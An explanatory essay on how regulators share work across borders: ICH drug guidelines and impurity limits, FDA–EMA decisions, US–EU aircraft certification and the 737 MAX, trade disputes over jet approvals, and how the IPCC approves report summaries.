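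The first version of E6, the ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, dates from 1996. The latest revision, E6(R3), began with a reflection paper, and the ICH took comments on it until March 2017 (*ICH Plan to Modernise Global Good Clinical Practice Guidance*). The ICH endorsed a concept paper for the revision in November 2019 and took the unusual step of publishing unfinished principles in April 2021 (Oakes 2021, *ICH shares "work-in-progress" update to GCP guidance*). It released the full draft on 19 May 2023 and adopted the final guideline in January 2025 (Eglovitch 2025, *ICH adopts E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practices*). The new text took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, and the FDA published it that September.

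The work took just over five years from concept paper to adoption. In a planning presentation, Bregnhoj and Sweeney had allowed about 24 months for one stage and 12 to 18 months for the other. The pandemic caused some of the delay because it stopped the experts from meeting in person. An annex on less traditional trials, such as those patients join from home, took longer. The ICH adopted it on 3 June 2026, and it takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027, nearly ten years after the first round of comments closed.

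The experts took three and a half years to get from the concept paper to a draft, then less than two years, including public consultation, to get from the draft to a final text. The ICH's new stability guideline also took about 19 months to go from draft to publication, which came on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*.

Under the revision, sponsors should concentrate their checks on errors that could hurt participants or make the results unreliable. After the public comments, the experts made room for remote and electronic consent, clarified who is responsible when a sponsor hires contractors, and shortened the section on handling data, according to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register. These changes are modest, but they address problems that people who run trials would notice.

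### How much of a carcinogen is acceptable?

Making a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it. Some are mutagenic, which means that they damage DNA and might cause cancer, and for many of them nobody has ever run a cancer study. Under an ICH guideline called M7, regulators accept up to 1.5 micrograms a day of such an impurity in a drug that people may take for life. If the daily dose of the drug is 500 mg, or half a gram, the limit in the tablet is:

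1.5 micrograms ÷ 0.5 grams = 3 micrograms per gram, or 3 parts per million

For a drug that people take at 50 mg a day, the limit would be 30 parts per million, because each patient takes less of the drug.

*Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* traces the limit of 1.5 micrograms a day to an FDA rule on chemicals that seep into food from packaging. Toxicologists analysed cancer data on more than 1,000 chemicals. They assumed that about 10% of all chemicals cause cancer, and estimated that at this dose 99% of chemicals would add less than 1 in 100,000 to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. By comparison, about two in five Americans develop cancer at some point.

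When good animal data exist for an impurity, a company can calculate a specific limit instead. *Extractables and Leachables in Pharmaceutical Products* describes the usual method. Toxicologists start from the daily dose at which half the animals develop tumours and assume that risk falls in a straight line with dose. Going from a risk of 1 in 2 to one of 1 in 100,000 then means dividing the dose by 50,000. For NDMA, a potent carcinogen, the starting dose in rats is about 0.096 mg per kilogram of body weight. For a person who weighs 50 kg, the limit is:

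0.096 mg ÷ 50,000 × 50 = 0.000096 mg, or 0.096 micrograms a day

That is about a sixteenth of the general limit. NDMA belongs to the N-nitroso compounds, one of a few especially potent groups that M7 excludes from the 1.5-microgram rule.

Most toxicologists regard the straight-line assumption as cautious, because cells can repair some damage at low doses. No experiment could show that 1 in 100,000 is the right risk to accept. Toxicologists who set limits for food often use 1 in a million, while drug regulators accept a higher risk because a medicine benefits the patient. By agreeing on M7, regulators therefore agreed on a method and on part of a decision, namely how much risk to accept.

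Regulators that share a rule may all ask the same questions, so several of them reviewing the same file will not necessarily catch more mistakes than one. In 2018 regulators learned that valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, contained NDMA when made at a certain Chinese factory. The factory had changed its chemical process in 2012, and neither the company nor the European and American authorities had considered that the new process might produce NDMA. M7 already treated such compounds as unusually dangerous, but nobody was looking for them in valsartan.

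### Why believe a foreign laboratory?

In the 1970s FDA investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest contract laboratories in the United States, had invented data. For example, its staff had replaced dead rats with live ones during studies. American regulators later judged most of the studies they audited to be invalid, and in 1983 a court convicted three former managers of fraud.

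The FDA responded with rules known as good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted an international version in 1981. The rules cover how a laboratory organises and records its animal and laboratory studies. The laboratory writes a plan before it starts, and a single study director is responsible for the whole study. Staff keep the raw data and sign and date every correction. Quality-assurance staff who take no part in the study check it while it is under way. Years later, an inspector should be able to trace a number in an animal study's final report back to a particular animal.

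The OECD built its system for Mutual Acceptance of Data on this basis. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the OECD's methods and under good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data for their own safety assessments. That is a firmer duty than world trade law imposes, but it applies only to the data, and each country still decides how to interpret them and whether to allow the chemical.

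Each government in the system has an authority that inspects its laboratories, and the OECD sends teams from other countries to watch these authorities at work. A regulator that doubts a foreign study can ask that country's authority to audit it. Countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have joined on the same terms. In *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), the OECD estimated that its work on chemicals, which centres on this system, saves governments and companies about €309 million a year. Pesticides and industrial chemicals account for most of the savings, so the figure is a poor guide to what drug companies save.

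Good laboratory practice makes a study hard to fake and easy to reconstruct, but it doesn't ensure that the test was well chosen, and it doesn't cover trials in people. Regulators check those trials by sending their own inspectors to hospitals and contract firms, sometimes abroad. In 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences, a firm in Hyderabad that tested generic drugs on volunteers, and found that its staff had manipulated heart traces, apparently for at least five years. The EMA then recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines whose approval rested on the firm's studies, so one country's inspection protected patients across the EU.

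Regulators also save effort on drug factory inspections, partly through the 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU, but they share less information than one might expect after so long. Those who inspect makers of active ingredients readily share their plans but have made only moderate progress on sharing reports, according to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*, and joint inspections have fallen by half.

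### Same file, different answers

The FDA and the EMA see much the same evidence about new medicines, and they usually reach the same decisions. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki et al., 2020), written by staff of the two agencies, compared the outcomes of 107 applications for new medicines that companies had submitted to both. The agencies agreed on 91% of first decisions, and on 98% after resubmissions and appeals. When they disagreed, the most common reason was that they had drawn different conclusions about how well the drug worked. The second most common reason was that companies had given them different clinical data. The EMA often received extra trials, or later results from the same trial.

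Those rates are high partly because most applications succeed. If two agencies each independently approved a random 95% of applications, they would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Companies also tend not to submit drugs that they expect an agency to reject. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outright conflict is rare than that the agencies reason alike.

*FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the FDA approved through its faster routes and other regulators approved later. In 19 of 28 cases, the EMA relied on the same pivotal trials, the main trials meant to show that a drug works, but differed from the FDA on at least one part of the analysis. Australia's regulator matched the FDA fully in 5 of 18 cases. Japan's regulator matched the FDA least, though it used the same pivotal trials in at least 9 of 15 approvals. The study did not include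 drugs that the other regulators turned down, so it can't show how often a different analysis led to a refusal.

The FDA and EMA also approve drugs at different times. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* found that, for drugs both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, the EMA was only about a month slower on average, but the gap for individual drugs ranged from 11 years in one direction to 9 years in the other. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that the FDA approved 15 of 17 breast cancer drugs first, with a median lead of 363 days.

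Two agencies disagreed over the same trial of lecanemab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reports the trial, in which 1,795 people received either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points and those on the placebo by 1.66, a difference of 0.45. Scans showed brain swelling or fluid in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab, compared with 1.7% of those on the placebo.

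The FDA gave the drug full approval in July 2023, with a prominent warning about swelling and bleeding in the brain. A year later the EMA's expert committee recommended refusing it, because it thought the benefit too small to justify that risk. After the company asked for a second review, the committee recommended approval in November 2024 for a narrower group, people with at most one copy of a gene variant that makes swelling more likely. In the trial, about 9% of treated patients in that group had swelling or fluid in the brain. The European Commission approved the drug for the same group in April 2025.

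The agencies accepted the 0.45-point difference but disagreed about whether patients and their families would notice it, and how much danger it was worth. A better shared file would not have settled those questions, nor the question of price in Britain. The drug regulator there approved lecanemab in August 2024, and the body that advises the health service on what to buy said in draft guidance the same month that the benefit was too small for the price.

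### Did industry lower the bar?

The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed studied the ICH's work on animal testing in the 1990s. In *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), they argued that companies and regulators had justified looser safety tests by appealing to innovation and scientific progress. They found it highly implausible that looser tests were progress for patients, who were supposed to get new drugs sooner in return.

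Some standards did become less demanding. For example, the ICH cut the longest toxicity studies in dogs and other non-rodents from 12 months to nine. The way the ICH works also supports the criticism to some extent. According to the account of industry's view that ICH published, regulators should neither add requirements to a guideline nor leave any out. A guideline therefore acts partly as an upper limit, which makes it harder for a cautious regulator to ask for a longer study. Patients had no comparable role in the ICH. In 2021, a former head of the EMA was still urging patient organisations to join.

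The ICH's defenders reply that longer tests aren't always better, and that needless tests kill animals and delay treatments. One old test for whether a drug causes cancer used at least 500 mice for two years. The ICH now accepts a six-month alternative that uses fewer than half as many mice, which are genetically modified. Its experts also concluded that regulators learned nothing useful from testing single large doses in two animal species.

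A shorter test lowers the standard only if the missing months would have revealed some harm, so settling the argument requires collecting evidence. The ICH's best answer to its critics is its later work on rats. From 2012 its experts examined whether they could predict the result of a two-year cancer study from what was already known about a drug. They spent eight or nine years comparing predictions with actual results before proposing that companies could skip the rat study for certain drugs. The earlier changes that Abraham and Reed wrote about were not tested as strictly.

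The FDA has joined companies in pressing for fewer animal tests. In April 2025 it announced that it would phase out its animal-testing requirement for antibody drugs and some other drugs, in favour of methods such as computer models and laboratory tests on human cells. But a company that sells worldwide will still have to run the animal studies as long as any other large regulator requires them.

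## When does one aviation authority accept another's aircraft certificate?

A drug regulator that receives the common file still reviews the evidence in it. An aviation authority can often skip most of that work by accepting a foreign authority's findings about an aircraft. Airlines all over the world fly Boeing and Airbus jets, but most of their governments have to rely on foreign findings because they don't employ enough engineers to check an airliner's design from scratch.

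### Aircraft and designs

The basic rule is Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. If the country where an aircraft is registered has certified it as airworthy, other countries must recognise the certificate, provided that the requirements behind it at least match ICAO's minimum standards. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper South Africa wrote for ICAO, quotes the rule.

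An airworthiness certificate confirms that one particular aircraft matches an approved design and is fit to fly. Because of Article 33, a Japanese airliner can land in Paris without French inspectors checking it first.

A type certificate shows that the issuing authority has found an aircraft design to meet its safety requirements. The manufacturer can then build hundreds of aircraft to that design. Article 33 does not require countries to accept a foreign type certificate. France has to let the Japanese airliner land, but if a French airline wants to buy the same model and register it at home, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must first approve the design.

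The main responsibility for a design lies with the state of design, the country whose authority supervises the company that holds the type certificate. That authority is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing and EASA for Airbus. It issues the first certificate and monitors the design for as long as anyone flies it. If a defect appears, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying the aircraft. Other authorities usually adopt these directives because the state of design has the test data and receives fault reports from around the world.

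ICAO sets the minimum standards and audits how well each country supervises aviation, but it does not certify aircraft itself. Some researchers have proposed copying this arrangement for AI.

### The agreement between the United States and the EU

The convention left out aircraft designs, so governments made bilateral agreements about them. The FAA (1982) described these as technical agreements rather than trade agreements, meant to spare manufacturers from repeating tests for every importing country. They still matter a great deal to trade, because a manufacturer can't sell aircraft to a country's airlines until that country has approved the design.

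The agreement between the United States and the EU has been in force since 2011. The two authorities, the FAA and EASA, write and revise its working rules themselves in a longer document, *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2019). Each authority promises to give the other's certification the same validity as its own. The FAA can also check an American design against European rules, and EASA then treats the result as if its own staff had produced it. Importing countries treat foreign laboratories' toaster tests similarly.

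The 2019 text is part of the sixth revision, which was in force when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. The seventh revision took effect on 18 November 2023, and the authorities amended it in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

### How a design crosses the Atlantic

Suppose an American company has designed a new airliner. It applies to the FAA, and the two agree on the certification basis, which is the list of requirements the design must meet. The list includes the general rules for large aircraft and special conditions for any feature those rules do not cover. The company then shows by calculation, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets each requirement. FAA engineers check part of this evidence. For the rest, the FAA relies on employees of the manufacturer whom it has authorised to act on its behalf.

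The company also applies to EASA for validation, through the FAA and usually long before the FAA has finished. How much EASA does next depends on the kind of project:

| Route | What the importing authority does | Typical project |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Issues no approval of its own, but audits a sample later | A minor design change |
| Streamlined validation | Issues its own approval without a technical review | A larger change that uses familiar technology |
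| Technical validation | Examines selected items, then issues its own approval | A new airliner |

The exporting authority classifies each project as "basic", which gets the streamlined review, or "non-basic", which gets the technical review. The FAA introduced the streamlined route in 2017 so that each side could make the best use of the other's expertise (FAA notice, reprinted in HeliHub, 2017). A new airliner nearly always needs the technical review because it contains something new or requires special conditions.

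In a technical review, EASA's engineers look at requirements that differ between Europe and the United States, exemptions and special conditions, and new technology. They also work from a published list of safety emphasis items, which are subjects on which EASA wants to see the evidence for itself. The 20-page list that EASA (2025) issued in December for large American aircraft dropped two items on off-the-shelf electronics and added multicore processors, in which programs running side by side on one chip can delay each other in ways that are hard to predict. EASA revises the list as it learns from earlier projects and from aircraft in service.

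For each item, EASA can examine the company's evidence itself or leave the finding to the FAA. EASA's pilots also fly the aircraft. Once the FAA has confirmed that the design meets the European requirements and EASA has resolved its own questions, EASA issues a second type certificate.

If the two authorities disagree about what a rule means, the one that wrote the rule prevails. Other disagreements go from the engineers to their managers and then to the Certification Oversight Board, a group of managers from both authorities. A higher board oversees the whole aviation agreement. No outside arbitrator can order either authority to issue a certificate.

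### How the authorities check on each other

The oversight board is also responsible for keeping the arrangement sound. Under the sixth revision, each authority audits a sample of the approvals it accepted or passed through the streamlined route. An EASA auditor, for example, can ask the FAA for the complete file on a project and check whether the FAA sorted it correctly. The authorities share what they learn from inspecting their own systems, and each may send observers to the other's internal audits if the board thinks it necessary. They must also tell each other about significant changes to their own systems, including changes in the work they delegate to manufacturers.

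Each year the board reviews figures on validation. For simpler projects, these are the number of applications and the time from application to approval. For harder projects, they also include the hours the authorities' staff worked and, for new designs, the flight-test hours and the number of new issues the authorities raised. The authorities have agreed to reduce the importing side's involvement, and these figures show whether they are succeeding. They don't show whether the importing side is missing anything, so a project in which EASA approved a dangerous aircraft quickly and with few questions would look like a success.

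The audits were a better check on quality, but a limited one. They mostly examined whether each side had followed the procedures, and neither side could use them to question an existing certificate unless it found an unsafe condition.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an airliner from the 1960s, with larger engines mounted further forward. When the nose was high, the new engines tended to push it higher. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved a surface on the tail to bring the nose down. The software relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

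Boeing's engineers classified an MCAS failure in normal flight as "major", partly because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. The rules allow a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure must be rarer than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one. If Boeing had classified the MCAS failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor.

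During flight tests, Boeing also made MCAS more powerful. It could now move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the earlier design. Some of the FAA engineers assessing the flight controls did not know about the change. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. About 1,500 of them were doing such work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

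The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. Their agreement required each authority to recognise the other's system of delegation, so when EASA accepted the FAA's findings, it also accepted findings that Boeing's own staff had made. When validating the aircraft, Brazil's regulator listed MCAS among the changes that pilots needed to learn about, although the FAA had agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

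On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the tail surface, and foreign authorities did the same. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

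### Who stopped flying first

China ordered its airlines to ground the MAX on 11 March, and Indonesia did so the same day. The FAA told other authorities it still considered the aircraft airworthy. On 12 March Singapore and Australia barred the MAX, followed by Britain, several other European countries, EASA for the whole EU, and India. That evening the FAA said its review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft, and that no other authority had sent it data that would justify doing so. Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March after its experts compared satellite tracks of the two flights that had crashed. The United States followed a few hours later, citing similar data and evidence from the crash site.

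The FAA had a point about the data, because on 11 and 12 March nobody had read the flight recorders. The authorities that acted first knew less about the aircraft than the FAA did, and differed from it mainly over how much evidence they needed before stopping the flights. But two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, and waiting for proof meant continuing to carry passengers. The FAA, which other authorities normally wait for, acted last, on 13 March.

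### Foreign regulators examine the FAA

The FAA then asked outsiders to join a review of how it had certified the flight controls. The members of this review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, were the FAA, NASA, and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019). Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired it. The panel first met in late April 2019 and delivered its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), to the FAA on 11 October.

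According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the review panel concluded that the FAA had known too little about the MCAS software to judge whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. Boeing's submissions described the software piecemeal, so nobody at the FAA had assessed it as a complete function. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project and signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees authorized to approve design changes.

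This inspection went much deeper than any audit under the US–EU procedures. It happened only after 346 people had died, and the panel could only recommend changes. Still, Chinese and American officials had examined the same files and endorsed the same criticisms of an American regulator. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the report a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading aviation authority.

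### Separate decisions to fly again

After an ordinary defect, other authorities would have accepted the FAA's decision on when the aircraft could fly. This time EASA told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes without delegating any of the work, and would carry out a broader review of the flight controls. It also wanted both accidents fully understood and pilots properly trained.

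The FAA's preliminary summary of its own review listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue, followed by the way MCAS reset itself and issued repeated commands. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the nose rose too high. The FAA also required some rewiring and simulator training for pilots.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to fly | Time between |
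|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |
| Transport Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | 22 months |
| EASA | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 22 months |
| China's aviation authority | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Nearly 33 months |

Canada and EASA, unlike the FAA, allowed pilots to pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning. EASA also initially barred the MAX from certain high-precision landing approaches. Boeing agreed to develop a third source for the angle that the two sensors measure. These differences are modest after two years' work, which suggests the authorities broadly agreed about what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

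China's delay is harder to interpret. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023, partly because the pandemic had cut demand. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a rival to the 737. Its regulators may also have been more cautious, as they had been in March 2019, but an outsider can't tell how much each of these factors mattered.

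### What changed in validation

In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems such as MCAS and bans them from pressuring employees who act for the FAA. The law also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

Foreign authorities now look more closely at American designs. According to Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, EASA is much more involved in reviewing flight controls, avionics and human factors for new Boeing aircraft such as the 777X than it might be for Canadian or Brazilian designs. Canada's approach seems to have changed even more. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told the Canadian Press that Canada had more or less rubber-stamped the MAX and now wanted to examine American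 designs in detail (paNOW, *Fact File*, 2026). He added that Transport Canada had also lost experienced staff, which slowed its reviews.

The FAA and EASA still recheck less of each other's work where the risk is lower. In a joint letter about simplified validation, they agreed to rely more on each other for such projects so that their experts could concentrate on innovative and riskier ones. This seems a sensible lesson to draw from MCAS. A few European engineers with time to study that one unfamiliar system from end to end might have exposed its flaws, while rechecking every routine part would not have.

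### The threat to Canadian aircraft

Canada's closer reviews soon became a trade issue. The FAA had certified four business jets from the American manufacturer Gulfstream between 2018 and 2025, but Transport Canada had approved none of them. According to Gradek, Transport Canada worried that ice could block their fuel systems in extreme cold. The FAA had granted an exemption from its fuel icing rule, which let Gulfstream sell the jets before dealing with the problem. Newsday reported that the company had until the end of 2026 to prove that the fuel systems of the two newest models, the G700 and G800, work properly in icing conditions.

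On 29 January 2026 President Trump accused Canada of "wrongfully, illegally" refusing to certify Gulfstream's jets. Bloomberg's *Bombardier Sees Gulfstream Nod in Canada Soon After Trump Threat* (2026) reported his threat that the United States would decertify all Canadian-made aircraft and put a 50% tariff on them unless Canada certified the jets. The obvious target was Bombardier, a business-jet maker based near Montreal. The president had no direct legal mandate to decertify aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft*. The FAA can withdraw a certificate for safety reasons, but Trump's complaint was about how Canada had treated Gulfstream.

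Canada certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February, as Morrison (2026) reported, and the G700 and G800 by 24 February. Transport Minister Steven MacKinnon denied that American pressure had influenced the approvals. He may be right, since the reviews had gone on for years and could have been nearly complete. Gradek thought the threat had been decisive. Canada approved the G700 and G800 while Gulfstream still had to give the FAA its proof about icing, which makes it harder to believe that new evidence alone explains the approvals.

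The truce ended after trade talks collapsed in August. Trump complained that Canada had blocked Gulfstream for ten years, although the FAA had certified the oldest of the four jets only in 2018. On 7 September he declared that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States, but he dropped the threat in October. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026), the company employs 1,500 people in Wichita, Kansas, where a Republican senator faced a difficult election. The government never acted against Bombardier, whose aircraft kept their American certificates because of the jobs in Kansas. A foreign manufacturer without an American factory could not count on the same protection.

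### China's C919 in Europe

The C919, a passenger jet from the Chinese state-owned company COMAC, competes with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. China's aviation authority gave it a type certificate in 2022. COMAC had first applied to EASA in 2019, according to Fortune (2024), but the pandemic interrupted the work. It renewed the application in November 2023 and asked EASA to finish by 2026. In 2025 EASA's director estimated that the work would take another three to six years.

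The EU and China have had an aviation safety agreement since 2020, which gives COMAC a route to a European certificate for its C919 jet. But EASA lacks the decades of experience with the Chinese regulator's work that it has with the FAA's, so it is examining the aircraft thoroughly. Its pilots began flying the C919 in Shanghai around the start of 2026, and by July they had found "no major hardware risks", according to two sources cited in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). Flight tests belong to the third of EASA's four steps, in which a company shows that its design meets the requirements, and the sources warned that a certificate was not imminent. It was still pending on 20 November, when *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) described European approval as a process of several years.

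China could put pressure on Europe because its aviation authority must approve each new Airbus before a Chinese airline can put it into service. *China stalls Airbus approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets* (The Standard, May 2026) reported that the authority had held back almost 20 aircraft for several months. Airbus referred only to an "administrative topic", which it said in April had been resolved. In *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (Reuters, 2026), two people familiar with the matter said China had appeared to be pressing EASA over the C919. EASA said its validation of the jet was progressing with full Chinese cooperation. China released the Airbus aircraft although EASA had not issued the C919's certificate.

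Neither dispute ended existing recognition. American airlines can still buy Canadian jets, and Chinese airlines can still buy Airbuses. Pressure seems to work better on approvals that are still pending, because a regulator has some choice in how fast it works and how many questions it asks. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it stopped asking too soon. EASA had a strong reason to resist, because certifying the C919 to free 20 Airbuses would have given airlines cause to doubt its other certificates, including those for Airbus.

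COMAC can do some business without EASA certification. According to Wu, by November 2026 airlines were flying the C919 or the smaller C909 to 12 countries outside mainland China, and carriers in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam were operating C909s. The owner of Malaysia Airlines is also interested in the C919, but one of its executives said the jet's prospects would improve once Western regulators had certified it (Chen, 2026, *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*).

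## How do governments and scientists agree on the text of an IPCC report?

The governments that belong to the IPCC, the climate panel, have to agree on a single text, whereas drug regulators can disagree about the same trial and aviation authorities about the same aircraft. The UN's environment programme and its weather agency set up the panel in 1988. According to the IPCC, it now has 195 member states. They include Saudi Arabia, which depends largely on oil exports, and the Maldives, much of which lies within a metre of sea level. Any of them can hold up a sentence in the summary that ministers read.

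The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. Separate working groups write its three main volumes, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and mitigation (mostly cutting emissions).

### From outline to final draft

A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Under procedures set out by the IPCC (2013), the member governments then decide whether to produce the report and, if so, agree on its chapters, timetable and budget. Governments can therefore shape a report before its authors are chosen. For example, oil-producing countries have sometimes objected to the term "fossil fuel" in an outline.

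Governments and observer organisations such as universities nominate authors, but the working group's bureau chooses them. The bureau is a small group of scientists whom the governments elect. It looks for a range of scientific views and regions and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors, and it can pick experts whom nobody nominated.

According to the IPCC, the bureaus picked 234 people from 64 countries for the 2021 physical science report: 167 lead authors, 36 review editors and 31 coordinating lead authors, who took charge of whole chapters. The IPCC did not pay them a salary. Lead authors work mainly from peer-reviewed papers, and they must describe scientific disagreements when more than one view has significant support.

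The authors of the 2021 report assessed about 14,000 publications. Chavelli, in *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6*, counted 13,487 different references in the chapters. Reviewers then commented on successive drafts, and an IPCC chart gives the numbers:

| Draft | Who reviewed it | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the report | Experts | 23,462 |
| Second draft, with a draft summary | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
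| Final draft of the summary | Governments | 3,158 |

In total, 1,891 experts and 47 governments sent 78,007 comments, or nearly 400 for each of the 198 people who wrote the chapters. About three-quarters of the member governments sent none. A comment may correct a spelling mistake or challenge a central estimate, so the total is a better measure of effort than of quality.

Each chapter has two to four review editors, who take no part in writing it. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment, and advise them on controversial points. A reviewer can't force the authors to change anything, but the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can look up which objections the authors rejected and the reasons they gave.

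### Approving the summary and accepting the chapters

The 2021 report was about 2,500 pages long, and its Summary for Policymakers was about 30. Governments approve the summary by having their delegates discuss and agree on each line. The scientists present each sentence, and any delegation may ask for a change. If the delegates cannot agree, a smaller group usually works on the sentence separately and returns with a proposal. The 2021 session lasted from 26 July to 6 August. It was the first that delegates held entirely online, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021).

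When governments accept the chapters, they agree that the text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject, but they don't go through it line by line. The cover must carry a notice that governments have not approved the text in detail. The lead authors remain responsible for the content.

The summary must also stay consistent with the chapters when governments change it, and the coordinating lead authors advise the delegates on whether it does. If a chapter reports that the sea has risen by 20 centimetres, a delegate can ask for a clearer sentence or an extra qualification, but the authors can refuse to change the figure to 10. The authors can't make the delegates keep the sentence, though, so the procedure protects readers much better against false statements than against omissions.

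Sometimes the authors also revise a chapter to match the summary. After the approval session in Madrid in 1995, the American climate scientist Benjamin Santer edited his chapter on the causes of warming, partly to match the summary. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, then accused the IPCC in the Wall Street Journal of corrupting peer review. Santer and the IPCC's leaders replied that he had followed the rules and that scientists had decided on the changes. Authors now have to give governments a written list of such changes.

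### Fixed words for uncertainty

Words like "probable" mean different things to different people, and in a negotiation each side can choose the meaning it likes. The IPCC therefore uses calibrated language, a set of terms with fixed meanings. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defined two scales.

Confidence is a judgement about whether a finding is valid. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. They have no formula for this, but more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. If ten studies reach the same result but all rely on one satellite, agreement is high but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because one faulty instrument could have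 skewed all ten results.

Confidence is not a probability. When authors can estimate a probability, from statistics, models or expert judgement, they can use the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

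The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely, and authors should use the most informative term. They may also use "extremely likely" for 95% or more. If they give a likelihood without mentioning confidence, the reader can assume their confidence is high or very high.

The IPCC's *Annex A* (2017) explains that in the 2007 assessment, the working group on physical science mostly used the likelihood scale, while the one on impacts used both the likelihood and confidence scales. The common guidance later made the volumes easier to compare, though author teams still combined the two scales in different ways.

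Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also said authors should include a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how they weighed the evidence. A sceptical official who reads "likely" in the summary can then look up the reasoning for it.

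### One finding from 1995 to 2021

The IPCC's best-known finding is that people are warming the climate. At Madrid in 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought hard against a sentence to that effect. The scientists had proposed calling the human influence "appreciable", and the delegates eventually settled on "discernible", a word suggested by the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin. Later reports put the finding more strongly:

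| Report | Finding in the summary | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on climate | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Over 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | 95–100% |
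| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None, stated as fact |

Scientists had good reasons to become more certain. The warming continued, the records grew longer and the models improved. The lower atmosphere also warmed while the stratosphere above it cooled, a pattern expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun.

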